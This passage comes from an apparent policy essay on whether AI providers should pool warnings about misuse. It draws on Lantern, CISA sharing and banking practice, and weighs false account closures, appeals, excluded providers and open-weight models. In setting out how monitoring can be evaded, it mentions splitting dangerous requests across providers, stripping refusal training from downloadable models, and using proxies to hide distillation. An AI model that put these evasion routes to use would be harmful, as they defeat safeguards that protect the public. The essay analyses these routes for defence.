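The service may also reach more organisations than it has participants, because some participants are ISACs, each of which serves many companies in one industry. A bank that leaves the government's service might still receive its indicators through an ISAC. Companies may also share more candidly in an ISAC than with a government agency, so the decline of CISA's service does not mean that cybersecurity sharing has declined overall.

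Companies still value the Act's protection. A stopgap measure keeps the Act in force only until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The protection may be necessary for sharing, but CISA's experience suggests that AI developers would also need other reasons to contribute.

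Lantern tries to supply one by expecting members to contribute regularly, whether by sending signals, giving feedback on other companies' signals, or reporting what they did with them. The number of companies that met this standard rose from 12 in 2024 to 23 in 2025. The standard is a modest version of the rating system that Naghizadeh and Liu recommend, and it gives a small company with no signals of its own a way to be useful.

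### When a warning is wrong

A bank may face a large fine if it keeps a launderer's account, but loses only one customer's business if it closes an innocent customer's account. It may therefore close a suspicious account without investigating properly. COSMIC's published count of closed accounts does not show how often this happened in Singapore. When Lantern admitted financial institutions, the Tech Coalition commissioned a human rights review, which started from the principle that access to financial services is a gateway to other rights.

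AI providers would face a similar temptation. If a customer pays $20 a month and a half-hour review costs $30 in staff time, closing the account is cheaper than checking it. Even careful reviews would harm many people if a pool flagged enough accounts. If reviewers wrongly closed one in 20 of the 7,500 innocent accounts that all three providers flagged in the earlier example, 375 people would lose access.

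A fair procedure would begin by notifying the customer. A bank may not tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, but AI providers face no such general ban. They could tell most customers that a warning from another company contributed to the closure of their account, and delay the notice only when an investigator asks them to. The customer could then offer an innocent explanation, such as a vaccine project or a shared laboratory account.

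Corrections would have to reach every company that received the mistaken warning. In Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can remove it. Companies removed 44,210 signals in 2025, including 453 with account information, but the total combines signals whose retention period had ended with signals that should not have been there. After a removal, the Tech Coalition keeps only the date and the type of signal, which protects privacy but would make it hard to identify the companies that had acted on a mistake. AI providers could instead keep a list of each warning's recipients, send all of them any retraction, and require them to reopen decisions that relied on the warning.

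Independent review is the most demanding part. Members of Lantern have to assess appeals from their own users, and outside consultants have reviewed the programme as a whole, but neither process gives a user an outside decision on their own case. For AI providers, a reviewer would need access to the original evidence from the company that sent the warning and the power to restore an account. The reviewer should also publish how many account closures were wrong, because otherwise nobody outside the companies could tell whether the warnings were improving.

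### Can a warning start a review without deciding it?

Supporters of sharing can answer much of this by pointing to Lantern's rule that a signal is only a reason to investigate. Under that rule, a false warning leads a stranger to spend a few minutes reviewing an innocent customer's account, which stays open unless the reviewer finds something wrong with it. BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, also recommended that companies act on a signal only after investigating it sufficiently.

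The rule works well when the recipient has enough evidence without the warning, as Block did when it could examine the payments in its own records. But an AI provider that receives a warning about a split request may find only one harmless question in the customer's history. A reviewer who judged that question alone would have to clear the customer, so a strict version of the rule would protect innocent people but also let someone who is splitting a request continue.

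The reviewer could catch a customer who split a request between providers only if the warning explained what the customer had obtained elsewhere. The first provider would then have to send a summary of the conversations, which American law may treat as protected contents. It would also be asking a competitor to rely on that summary as evidence in the review, without being able to inspect the conversations.

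A warning may also influence how reviewers read an ordinary question. Providers could measure this by having other reviewers judge a sample of the same accounts without seeing the warnings. If these reviewers cleared many more accounts, the warnings had either given the first reviewers useful context or made them too suspicious. An outside expert could then examine the disputed cases.

### Providers outside the pool

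The Frontier Model Forum includes neither SpaceXAI nor any startup, as Just Security points out. If only its members shared warning signs, they would miss any piece of a split request that went to a company outside the forum.

Smaller companies may be especially important to include. BSR warned that offenders can move to small platforms, including ones outside the United States and the European Union, because these platforms have fewer moderators. It thought Lantern could help small companies decide which accounts to examine first, but Lantern admits only companies with staff who can investigate signals by hand. That requirement protects innocent users, but it may exclude the companies that most need help. The larger members of an AI pool could solve this by paying for a review team that small providers share.

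Deciding whether to include foreign providers is harder. DeepSeek and Moonshot serve customers who might also use American models, so their records could help piece together a split request. But American developers accuse both companies of copying their models and are unlikely to want to show them how they detect misuse. The American developers could share a few identifiers with foreign companies in the most dangerous cases and keep their methods private.

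Resellers often know more about the customer than the developer does, because they take the payment and open the account. AI developers could borrow from the IGSC's rule on resellers of pathogen DNA and require their own resellers to give each user a consistent code and keep records that would let an investigator identify the user after a serious warning. The proxy services that hid the people distilling Anthropic's models would refuse, but a developer could then stop supplying them for refusing.

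### Models that anyone can download

Pooling records cannot help detect people who run a downloadable model on their own computers, because no provider receives their requests. The developer may have trained the model to refuse dangerous questions, but Just Security notes that users can cheaply remove that training.

The best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten in 2025.

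Meserole gave Congress a similar figure, saying that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped narrow the lead to four to six months. He was comparing them with foreign models in general, but the Chinese developers accused of distillation release the resulting models for anyone to download.

If a new closed model gave people a dangerous ability that no downloadable model offered, a pool of closed providers might have roughly four to seven months before someone could get the same help unobserved from a downloadable model. Developers could use that time to fix vulnerable software or improve DNA screening. The pool might remain useful for longer if the best downloadable models needed expensive hardware, because many people would then use them through hosting companies, which could monitor requests and join the pool.

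### Where a partial pool still helps

A pool that only some companies join is most useful against distillation. Someone who wants to copy Claude has to get answers from Claude and cannot substitute an older downloadable model. The few companies with models worth copying could therefore address most of the problem by themselves, though they would still need cooperation from resellers.

Sharing warning signs would also help detect attempts at tasks that need the newest abilities, such as the most difficult kinds of hacking, for as long as closed models stay ahead of open ones. It could also catch offenders who use popular services out of habit or carelessness. Lantern's members still find many offenders on well-known platforms, even though less carefully monitored ones exist.

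Sharing warning signs would do little about harms that people can already cause with last year's models. Someone who wants help writing scam messages can already use a downloadable model, so a pool that concentrated on such cases would mostly expose innocent customers' requests for very little benefit.

Biological weapons fall between these cases. A downloadable model may answer some of the questions, but the person still needs materials, equipment and often synthetic DNA. Fraudsters likewise need somewhere to receive the money. Lantern began with technology companies and then admitted financial institutions, which have since reported finding extortion payments they would otherwise have missed. An AI pool could exchange its most serious warnings with DNA makers and banks, which may see a later stage of the plan whichever model the person used.
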